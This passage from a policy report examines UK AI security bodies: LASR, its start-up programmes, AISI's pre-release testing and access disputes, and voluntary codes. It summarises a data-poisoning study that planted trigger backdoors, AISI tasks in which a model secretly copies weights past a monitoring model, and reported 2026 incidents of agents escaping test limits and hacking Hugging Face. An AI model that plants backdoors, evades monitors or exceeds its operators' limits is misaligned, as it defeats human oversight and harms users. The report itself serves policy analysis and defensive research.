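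**Plexal**, a consultancy in east London, handles LASR's work with industry. It had already run several cyber security programmes for the government, including NCSC For Startups. It provides a shared workspace, introduces start-ups to large firms and investors, and tries to turn research into products. It also asks companies what problems they have had when adopting AI, hoping the answers will influence later research. Plexal has a commercial interest in the view that AI security needs organisations that bring people together, though this doesn't make the view wrong.

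### Cisco and the start-ups

In May 2025, at the NCSC's annual CyberUK conference, McFadden named Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, as LASR's first technology partner. According to Plexal, he hoped the company would be "a trailblazer where others can follow". LASR said the collaboration included GCHQ and the NCSC and would run research and demonstration projects from the North West of England, where GCHQ has an office in Manchester.

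In Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI*, Adele Every, who runs the company's British public-sector business, listed Cisco's contributions as strategic advice, "investment alignment", support for start-up competitions and help with presenting the results. She gave no sum. Cisco sells AI security products, so it also gains an early look at firms that it might later supply, work with or buy. The catalytic model is supposed to work this way, since companies usually join such partnerships for commercial benefit, but it means that a technology partner is likely to favour problems with a market.

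Cisco's first visible contribution was to help Plexal with a ten-week programme for small firms, which ran from late August to the end of October 2025. Firms had to apply by 9 July. Those chosen received funding, mentoring, desks in London and a secure testbed for testing their products. The programme's three themes all concerned AI agents, though Cisco and Plexal worded them a little differently.

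Under the first theme, firms worked on how agents find one another and check each other's identity. For example, a company's software agent that books a hotel room by negotiating with the hotel's agent needs a way to tell the real hotel from an impostor. Web browsers can check a website's certificate, but the equivalent for agents is still new and not widely used.

Another theme was the security of the platforms and tools developers use to build and run agents. This is mostly familiar work, but an agent's tools are a more attractive target than ordinary software because the agent may have access to so much else.

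The remaining theme was data. Plexal asked for work on "confidential compute" and retrieval-augmented generation. In confidential computing, a protected part of the processor handles the data, so that even the company that owns the server cannot read it. The lettings agency's assistant used retrieval-augmented generation when it searched old emails before drafting a reply. A firm that combined the two could keep tenants' bank details from the cloud provider. But the assistant could still follow instructions in a hostile email, because the protected processor would run the model on whatever text the search found.

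Ten weeks is long enough to build a prototype and show that an idea is feasible, but probably too short to find out how well a defence withstands a determined attacker. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Towards the end of 2025 LASR invited small British firms to apply for a second programme, this time on supply chains, which Cisco and the government sponsored. The organisers wanted ways to monitor AI on equipment at sites such as power stations, to establish where AI components come from and to check that nobody has altered a model during its life. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* named the three firms chosen in early 2026:

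- Mind Foundry, an Oxford spin-out that works in defence and national security, turns data from complex sensors into information that people can act on.
- Secure Agentics makes software that watches agents and intervenes if they appear to be compromised or behave in unintended ways.
- Tikos Technologies examines the inside of a model, tracing which parts of the network are active, to look for weaknesses and possible misuse.

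Secure Agentics and Tikos have taken almost opposite approaches. Tikos's method could in principle reveal a backdoor before anyone uses the model, but researchers still understand only a small part of what happens inside large networks. A monitor like Secure Agentics' does not depend on that understanding, and it works the same way whether an agent misbehaves because of a backdoor, a hostile email or a badly worded instruction. But it acts late, perhaps after the agent has sent a file to the wrong person. A cautious buyer might well want both. Plexal was announcing the start of the work, so it described what the products are for but not how well they performed.

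Neither LASR nor ministers widely publicised any additional government funding or second technology partner for the laboratory in 2026. Plexal used to host LASR Connect, an online community for people working on AI security, but by July 2026 LASR had archived it and was directing visitors to its main website.

### Looking for the research

Papers that name LASR as a funder are hard to find. In late March 2026 the research page of LASR's website described three themes (supply chains, agents and infrastructure) and had one untitled item, dated 24 March 2025, but named no papers. In late May 2026 the home page's section for the latest findings was still empty, and the descriptions of doctoral projects were still Latin placeholder text.

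The site is also an unreliable guide to LASR's programmes. In March 2026 the LASR opportunities page listed a supply-chain call open until 16 July, although Plexal had already announced the three winning firms for its own supply-chain programme. LASR may have opened another round, or the date may be a leftover placeholder. The page listed no doctoral places.

The researchers may be active even though the website is neglected. Doctoral students often publish little in their first year or two, authors do not always name the programme that funded them, and some results may be secret.

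The data-poisoning experiment with 250 planted documents, in which the Alan Turing Institute took part, shows how hard it can be to tell who funded research. In the acknowledgements of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the researchers thank "His Majesty's Government" for its support but do not mention LASR. They also thank the team behind Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that DSIT helped to fund. The government clearly contributed, but there is no good reason to credit LASR in particular.

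The study is relevant to LASR because poisoned models are among the main risks in its supply-chain theme. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random word fragments. The attack counted as a success only if the model still wrote normally without the trigger. A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did, and these made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

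The researchers also poisoned the data used in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

These results set a high standard for filters. If 250 documents have to get through, a filter that removes 99% of poisoned text will stop an attacker who plants 1,000 documents but not one who plants 25,000, and publishing 25,000 web pages is cheap. But making a model produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a disaster. The researchers did not show that so few documents could plant a more complicated behaviour in a much larger model, or that such a behaviour would survive developers' later safety training.

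Oxford's GCSCC has drafted a "National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric", which a government can use to assess its existing abilities and decide what to improve. The centre credits a programme of work with the British government and does not name LASR, but the metric may well be part of LASR's work because Oxford took on national preparedness when it joined. The metric could help a country that doesn't know where to start. Its value will depend on whether countries that score well suffer fewer or less damaging attacks, which nobody can know while it is still a draft.

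### Which problems get attention

DSIT has twice paid universities to survey research on AI security. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* covered about 18,000 publications, of which the researchers analysed more than 415 in detail. More recently, Edward Austin, Tessa Wilkie and Nick Race of Lancaster University used automated methods to identify more than 9,100 sources published since 2020, sort them by theme and find which subjects researchers had neglected. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists five neglected subjects. The table compares them with LASR's themes and its two programmes for start-ups.

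| Gap found by Lancaster | Nearest work in LASR | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing or verifying the integrity of data | Data theme of the 2025 start-up programme | Partial |
| Security of the infrastructure under generative AI and agents | Infrastructure and agent themes | Close |
| Risks to and from users, such as reliance on false or malicious output | Tikos's work on detecting hallucinations | Slight |
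| How others developed and trained a model | Supply-chain theme | Close |
| Disposing of models safely | None evident | None evident |

LASR therefore covers the gaps on infrastructure and the origin of models fairly well. The Lancaster team also expects more research on agents, which it regards as an emerging threat with significant gaps. LASR devoted its whole first start-up programme to agents.

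Data integrity is a less certain match. The Lancaster team wants methods that formally guarantee that data is safe and authentic, but a start-up with ten weeks and a testbed is more likely to produce a tool that detects some suspicious data. Formal guarantees need mathematicians who can work on them for several years, so Oxford's doctoral students would be better placed to attempt them, if any have chosen the subject.

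A retired AI model can still cause harm. If the lettings agency had trained a model on its own emails, a copy left on an old server might reveal tenants' details to whoever bought the machine. Deleting the original emails would not help, because the model may have memorised parts of them. The government's voluntary code of practice for AI already has a principle on disposing of data and models, so officials are asking companies to do something that researchers have barely studied. The market for secure disposal is also small, because few customers will pay extra for a product they have stopped using. LASR's emphasis on commercial products makes it less likely to fill this gap, although the case for public money is strongest where companies have no reason to spend their own.

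The Lancaster survey counted peer-reviewed publications, but in this fast-moving field much of the important work on language models and agents first appears as preprints or company reports. Some of the gaps may therefore be smaller than they look. Paper counts also don't show which weaknesses attackers exploit. Researchers may have ignored one subject because it is unimportant, and published thousands of papers on another, such as stickers on stop signs, without stopping many real attacks. GCHQ and the NCSC could help identify these weaknesses because they see incidents that academics do not.

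One way for them to do so is the NCSC's research problem book, a public collection of questions it wants researchers to answer. In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new chapter on AI. Paul J and Brad A's introduction to the chapter began with the latest models' effects on both attackers and defenders, and with a Five Eyes warning that AI was making cyber threats faster and larger in scale. The Lancaster team was concerned instead with weaknesses in AI systems themselves, though research on agents could address both concerns. A public list of problems costs very little and can reach academics at universities with no connection to LASR, but anyone who takes up a problem will still have to find funding.

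## Security by testing frontier models: the AI Security Institute

AISI has much more money than LASR and has achieved more. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its weakness is that it depends on developers to give it access to unreleased models, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of the leading developers not to do so.

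### Why a civilian institute

The case for AISI starts from the idea that a government cannot rely on what AI companies say about their own models. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model it is about to release has a commercial reason to play it down. Even an honest company cannot easily compare its model with its rivals' unreleased ones.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that new laws need expert institutions behind them. His example was the laws Parliament passed to protect children in factories, which achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. AISI lacks a power comparable to the right those inspectors had under the Act of 1833 to enter any working mill.

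Another argument for keeping AISI outside the intelligence agencies is that more people will work with it. AISI hires from AI companies and universities, and many of these people would hesitate to join an intelligence agency where most of their work would stay secret. AISI publishes much of its research and gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect.

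Developers may also find a civilian tester easier to trust. GCHQ attacks foreign networks as well as defending British ones, so a company might worry that it would keep a flaw secret for its own use. AISI can only partly ease that worry because, according to its research agenda, it shares findings with national security partners.

The last argument is that some risks involve no attacker, while GCHQ and the NCSC exist mainly to deal with adversaries. *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament, described several cases from summer 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents, and so had AISI, which suggests that expert testers also have trouble containing agents.

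In one project on these risks, AISI researchers studied whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. They broke this down into smaller abilities and wrote 50 tasks to measure them, according to the institute's agenda. In one task, a model has to do a legitimate job while secretly copying a model's weights out of the system, and a second model checks for suspicious activity. A model that fails every task probably cannot replicate itself yet. If a model passes them all, its developer has good reason to add controls, even though the model might still fail on the real internet.

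### Staff, computers and money

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and, at the time of the Bletchley summit, turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, later accepted in evidence to a House of Lords committee that the government's AI white paper of March 2023 had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, at least in tone. He said that much of the government's effort since the white paper had gone into the taskforce and the summit.

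By October 2026 the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts, according to Narayan, in fields such as machine learning, biology and cyber security. Job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top of the range, more than half of the pay was a special allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that AISI has recruited very well. Its staff can examine models before anyone else outside the developer, which probably helps to attract them. If so, losing that access would also make it harder to hire.

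Ministers promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. AISI needs much less computing power than a developer, because it can test a closed model on the developer's own servers. It still needs machines to run models that anyone can download, and to train models from scratch for experiments such as the data-poisoning study.

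AISI's funding in 2025 was about £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money would cover.

Ministers did not say how long LASR's initial £8.22 million was meant to last either, so any comparison of annual spending needs an assumption.

| If LASR's grant covered | LASR per year | AISI per year | AISI's funding as a multiple of LASR's |
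|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £8.22 million | £66 million | 66 ÷ 8.22 = 8.0 |
| Two years | £8.22 million ÷ 2 = £4.11 million | £66 million | 66 ÷ 4.11 = 16.1 |
| Three years | £8.22 million ÷ 3 = £2.74 million | £66 million | 66 ÷ 2.74 = 24.1 |

The taskforce's initial £100 million was also about twelve times LASR's initial grant of £8.22 million, though the two sums may not have covered equal periods. The actual gap in resources is smaller, because LASR's partners contribute staff and premises on top of the grant. The two bodies' costs also differ, because LASR supports students and start-ups, while AISI employs experienced engineers and has to keep up with every major model release.

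### What the developers let AISI see

At the Bletchley summit, several governments and leading AI companies backed testing new models before release. AISI has since worked with developers under voluntary arrangements. Some of these are set out in memoranda of understanding, which record each side's intentions but are not legally binding.

Before a release, a developer may let AISI's staff question a nearly finished model and set it tasks. Testers often need more than the version that customers will get, because if a model refuses to help design a weapon, they cannot tell whether it could have helped. In 2025 OpenAI therefore gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and let testers read the reasoning of its misuse monitor. Anthropic provided early versof its safeguards and several set-ups, ranging from unprotected to fully protected. AISI's staff looked for ways around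 the protections and told the companies what they found. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to go beyond testing and share models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research.

After a model is released, AISI can test the version the public uses and check whether earlier fixes work. It needs less help from the developer for this, since anyone with an account can run some of the same tests. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one without its protections.

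Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the developer decides which models to submit, how long the testers get and what to do about their findings.

Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access despite the companies' agreement at the summit.

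On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it was offering only to selected American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

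The Trump administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and Anthropic had begun to hold back before the first. The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI may lose early access if the American government objects, even when the developer is willing to provide it.

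### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, a few days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety.

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, partly through a competition to find ways of reducing bias in AI. "Always" was an exaggeration, because when ministers launched the institute in 2023, they said it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

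Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was deeply concerned that the new remit left out bias. Other critics suspected that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration and feared that the institute would neglect dangers from the models themselves.

AISI's later research agenda lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science
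- other criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which covers loss of control
- societal resilience, or how society copes as AI spreads
- human influence, such as manipulation and deception by AI

Birtwistle was right about bias, which is not on the list. The fear that AISI would stop working on loss of control was wrong, since it still studies that risk. AISI therefore examines only some kinds of harm that no attacker intends. Its programme does not cover a model that marks down job applicants because of their race, even though such a model could harm many people.

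AISI's work on crime fits its new name better. Its researchers wrote questions that a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle money without a company's internal controls detecting it, and put them to a range of models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The researchers acknowledged that the tests used only text and one question at a time. A real fraudster could rephrase a question or keep asking, so the tests may make some models look safer than they are.

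### The push for legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Kyle said he wanted to make the testing agreements legally binding and to move AISI out of his department. Two years later the government had done neither.

The incidents of summer 2026 made the delay harder to defend. In July OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In September Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety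 law*, 2026). By late October Taylor was asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose (*The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI took almost two months to answer the committee's July request for a meeting, then offered a date during the parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) called for urgent arrangements for a meeting.

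At the meeting on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why safety concerns had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

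The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect the institute's access to talent. It also found ten gaps in the British framework, including that there was no legal power to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no duty to report incidents. Nobody in government had the power to halt a release. The committee wanted stronger safeguards before developers released models that they could not take back, and better protection for whistleblowers.

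According to the committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Disagreement is the hardest of these to deal with, because AISI could have complete access to a model, conclude that it was dangerous and still be unable to stop its release. The committee therefore treated the power to stop a release as a separate gap from the right of access. It thought that the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. On that view, AISI would supply the evidence for ministers' decisions.

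Ministers have not ruled out a law. In September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to a specific measure.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. The institute announced the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

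The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without humans. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

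On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies.

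According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to offer its expertise to other countries.

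The letter probably strengthened a view Burnham already held. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote it, and he told MPs that his intervention also drew on talks with the companies and other leaders. But the directors gave him a scientific judgement he could read out in public, which an intelligence agency can less easily provide.

None of the measures his office announced that day would force a developer to give AISI a model. Burnham asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Byrne welcomed the principles but doubted that the companies would follow them, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

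### What legal powers could cost

Some of AISI's supporters do not want it to have legal powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making AISI independent of government departments but argued against turning it into a regulator.

The usual worry is that giving AISI legal powers would make developers less cooperative. Developers share much with AISI that a law probably wouldn't list, such as unfinished safeguards, unprotected models and frank conversations between engineers. A company that thought AISI might use this material to fine it or block a release would have its lawyers check everything first. It might then provide only what the law required, and AISI could see less than it does now, despite having a guaranteed right of access.

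This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies would behave, and they have an interest in encouraging that prediction. They also would not want to lose AISI's skilled testers, who find flaws before criminals do. The record of voluntary access is mixed. Goodwill was not enough to give AISI access to every model in 2024, or to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

A British law requiring testing might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 either. Byrne's committee noted that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one to British customers. If American officials asked a company to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company might delay its British release. A law would be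 more useful against a developer that was already selling in Britain and did not want its models tested.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for British companies that test AI, and the national accreditation service could then certify those companies. They also suggest that AISI could do more research, for example on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would give AISI useful work during another dispute with Washington, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

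Parliament could also give the powers to a separate regulator and leave AISI as a scientific adviser. Britain does something similar in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another enforces the rules, so that pilots and airlines can speak more freely to the investigators. Developers would still want to know when AISI would pass its findings to the regulator. If it never did, the regulator would have to hire its own experts, competing with AISI for the same few people.

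## Whether voluntary guidance changes what organisations do

Britain has no regulator for AI security, so it relies mostly on published advice. People who agree on which practices companies should adopt disagree about whether advice is enough.

Supporters of voluntary guidance expect it to spread through standards, procurement and insurance. A standards body turns the advice into numbered requirements, a hospital writes the standard into its contracts, and an insurer asks about it before quoting a price. A supplier then has to comply or lose the sale, even though no law requires it.

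Sceptics reply that firms put off paying for security work unless the law requires it. If the lettings agency's assistant sends a tenant's bank details to a fraudster, the tenant may lose more than the agency does, so the agency has too little reason to pay for precautions. A standard can help the agency choose a safer supplier, but it doesn't give the agency more reason to prevent the tenant's losses.

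The NCSC thinks some organisations need more than advice. In the NCSC's *Cyber security resilience bill policy statement*, its director of national resilience called the announcement of a cyber security bill "a landmark moment" in tackling threats to water, power and healthcare. It is harder to decide what to do about AI developers and the many ordinary firms outside those services.

### From guidelines to a European standard

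The 2023 guidelines became the basis for DSIT's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The code's thirteen principles cover the guidelines' four stages and add a fifth, the end of a system's life.

The guidelines were for "providers". DSIT divided the work among several parties:

- **Developers** create or adapt a model or system.
- **System operators** put it to use in their own infrastructure.
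- **Data custodians** control who may use the data and keep it intact.
- **End-users** are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- **Affected entities** are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

Most of the duties apply to developers, system operators and data custodians. One organisation can have several roles. The lettings agency is a system operator because it uses somebody else's model, and it is also the custodian of its tenants' data. It may be a developer too, since its programmers adapted the system. A business that only resells other companies' models is probably outside the code, and DSIT refers it to separate codes on software and governance.

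DSIT planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard. It announced in DSIT (2025) that it would submit the text to ETSI and later update the code to match the result. That April, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification with the same thirteen principles. Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* identifies the planned companion document as TR 104 128, which explains how to meet the requirements. According to the NCSC, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP, a software security non-profit, led work on the guide.

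A technical specification is quicker for ETSI to produce than a full European Standard, which national standards bodies must approve and then adopt in their own countries. The NCSC wanted the specification upgraded to a European Standard to help align the text with the EU's AI Act. ETSI published the standard, EN 304 223, around the beginning of 2026.

This makes the standard easier for buyers across Europe to cite, but companies can still ignore it. Following it also does not let companies presume they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

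### From advice to "shall"

The requirement on cryptographic hashes shows how the wording changed. The 2023 guidelines listed hashes among the things a provider's documentation should include. Under the code, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so that recipients can check the components are authentic. ETSI kept the requirement and the word "shall".

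The new version is more demanding, since a developer could have followed the 2023 advice by keeping the hashes in its own files. The change mainly helps organisations that download models. The lettings agency only sends queries to a model on the developer's servers, so it has no file to check.

DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code" and "should" as a recommendation. A developer that releases no hashes therefore cannot honestly claim to follow the code, but it breaks no law. A requirement becomes legally binding when it is included in a contract. For example, a hospital could sue a model supplier for breach of contract if the supplier had promised to meet the ETSI standard but released no hashes.

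Other recommendations changed by different amounts, and at least one disappeared.

| Subject | 2023 guidelines | 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Include them in the documentation | Developers *shall* release them with shared components |
| A model's access to other systems | Limit what the model can set in motion | Developers and operators *shall* grant only the permissions it needs |
| Risks the maker cannot remove | Tell customers | Developers *shall* tell operators, who *shall* tell end-users |
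| Public training data | Document the sources | Developers *shall* record where it came from and *should* note the web address and date |
| Major updates | Test them as new versions | Developers *should* do so |
| Audit logs for customers | Provide good logs at no extra charge | No equivalent |

The rule on risks that the developer cannot remove is probably the most useful for the lettings agency. A developer that follows the code has to warn the agency that prompt injection may have no complete fix, and the agency has to tell its staff.

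A developer could use the record of web addresses to check whether it had trained on pages that researchers later found to contain poisoned text. DSIT accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. But the detail needed for such a check is only recommended, with a "should", so a developer could meet the requirement with a much vaguer record.

The code also does little to spread adoption from organisations to their suppliers. An organisation that works with an outside provider "shall" investigate it, but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the code. If the second provision had also used "shall", every organisation following the code would have had to require its suppliers to follow it too. That might have put off small firms, which have little influence over the companies that make their models.

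### What is known about uptake

Nobody has measured how the 2023 guidelines affect what organisations do or how often attacks on them succeed. The agencies issued the guidelines everywhere at once and kept no register of adopters, so there is no obvious comparison group. Nor has anyone published audit results for firms that follow the 2025 code.

The best-known figures come from DSIT's consultation on the draft code, which ran from May to August 2024. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, mostly from organisations, with 80% supporting the plan for a code followed by a standard. According to the NCSC, 11% opposed the plan and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

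These figures measure support for the code, not how many organisations follow it. The respondents chose to take part, and supporting a voluntary code does not commit anyone to following it. Some companies may have supported the proposal because the alternative was a law. The main request, for more guidance on how to implement the code, was a more useful result. It suggests that some firms might fail to follow the code because they do not know how.

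Some evidence on behaviour comes from the UK government's *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024), a collection of surveys and literature reviews that accompanied the consultation. In one survey of about 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. These businesses may still have been protected, because much of the 2023 advice is ordinary cyber security. The survey took place too soon after the guidelines to show their effect, so it is mainly useful as a baseline if the government asks the same questions again.

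OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contributed to the 2023 guidelines, but in FAR.AI's tests Google's model was far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Helping to write the guidelines evidently did not guarantee a strong defence, though three models are far too few to show whether the guidelines made a difference.

#### Older schemes

Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic cyber security, has a longer record, dating from 2014. Some government contracts require it, and many small firms that certify receive free cyber insurance, both of which have helped uptake. According to DSIT, organisations received 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 46,245 were at the basic level and 15,185 at the higher "Plus" level. The total was about 4% higher than in the year to March.

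Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so even if each certificate went to a different business, only about 4% would have one. The true share is probably lower, because a firm must get the basic certificate before the Plus version, so some firms hold both. In the government's 2025 survey of 2,180 businesses, only about 12% had heard of the scheme. Voluntary certification can therefore reach tens of thousands of firms over a decade and still leave nearly all businesses without a certificate.

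The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of that gap is probably because careful firms are more likely to get certified, but it is large enough to suggest that the controls help. The controls are basic measures such as firewalls, software updates and restricted accounts, and would do little against prompt injection.

Ministers are now trying to get large firms to spread Cyber Essentials. More than 140 have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to require the certification across their supply chains. A large firm with thousands of suppliers could have more influence than a leaflet. DSIT counts signatures, but the number of suppliers that have certified because of the pledge would be a better measure.

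Smart devices are an even closer precedent. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code with thirteen guidelines for makers of internet-connected products such as cameras and doorbells. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020, much as it later did with the AI code. One guideline asked makers to publish a policy on how researchers could report security flaws. Publishing such a policy takes little work, and outsiders can easily check whether a maker has done it.

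The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked more than 300 makers around the world and found that about 10% had a vulnerability disclosure policy in 2018 and 27% had one in 2022. That is progress, but nearly three-quarters still lacked a policy four years after the UK's code of practice came out. Not all of the increase was due to voluntary guidance, since by 2022 makers could see that a British law was coming.

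Parliament then legislated, and since April 2024 makers of consumer devices have had to tell people how to report flaws, stop using universal default passwords and state how long they will provide security updates. The law covers only a few of the thirteen guidelines, but the voluntary work had given ministers tested wording and an international standard to build on. The sceptics are right that most makers did not act on advice that was cheap to follow, but supporters can fairly argue that the law would have been harder to write without the guidance.

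### What the law requires already

No British law requires organisations to follow the AI code. Several general laws can still apply to an insecure AI system.

Data protection law is the most relevant to ordinary firms. The lettings agency must take appropriate measures to protect its tenants' personal data, whether or not AI is involved. If the assistant leaked bank details, the agency would normally have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of finding out. But this law covers only personal data, and an attack that stole a model's weights or made a chatbot useless might not involve any.

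The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 cover operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. These organisations must manage risks to their systems and report serious disruption. A hospital trust in scope must therefore consider the risks from any AI its services depend on, although the regulations were not written with AI in mind.

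The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update these regulations. Ministers introduced it in the Commons in November 2025, and it went to the Lords in June 2026. It would add duties for data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The law firm Travers Smith notes in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the Bill would cover foreign companies that provide the relevant services in Britain. The firm considers the Bill narrower than NIS2, the EU's equivalent, and less prescriptive about what organisations must do.

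As introduced, the Bill would require organisations to give an initial warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Twelve regulators would enforce the regime and could recover their costs from the organisations they oversee, and many measures would take effect in phases after the Bill became law, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*.

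Most British firms that use AI would remain outside the regime. A minister told Parliament during a debate on the Bill that "we regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief. The lettings agency would have no new duties, and selling it a model would not in itself create any for an AI developer.

Guidance would still matter to the organisations that the Bill does cover. The NIS Regulations leave operators to work out which measures are appropriate, and many regulators assess those measures using the Cyber Assessment Framework, which is NCSC guidance. Regulators could use the ETSI standard in a similar way for AI, which would give organisations a legal reason to follow it.

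### The AI changes of October 2026

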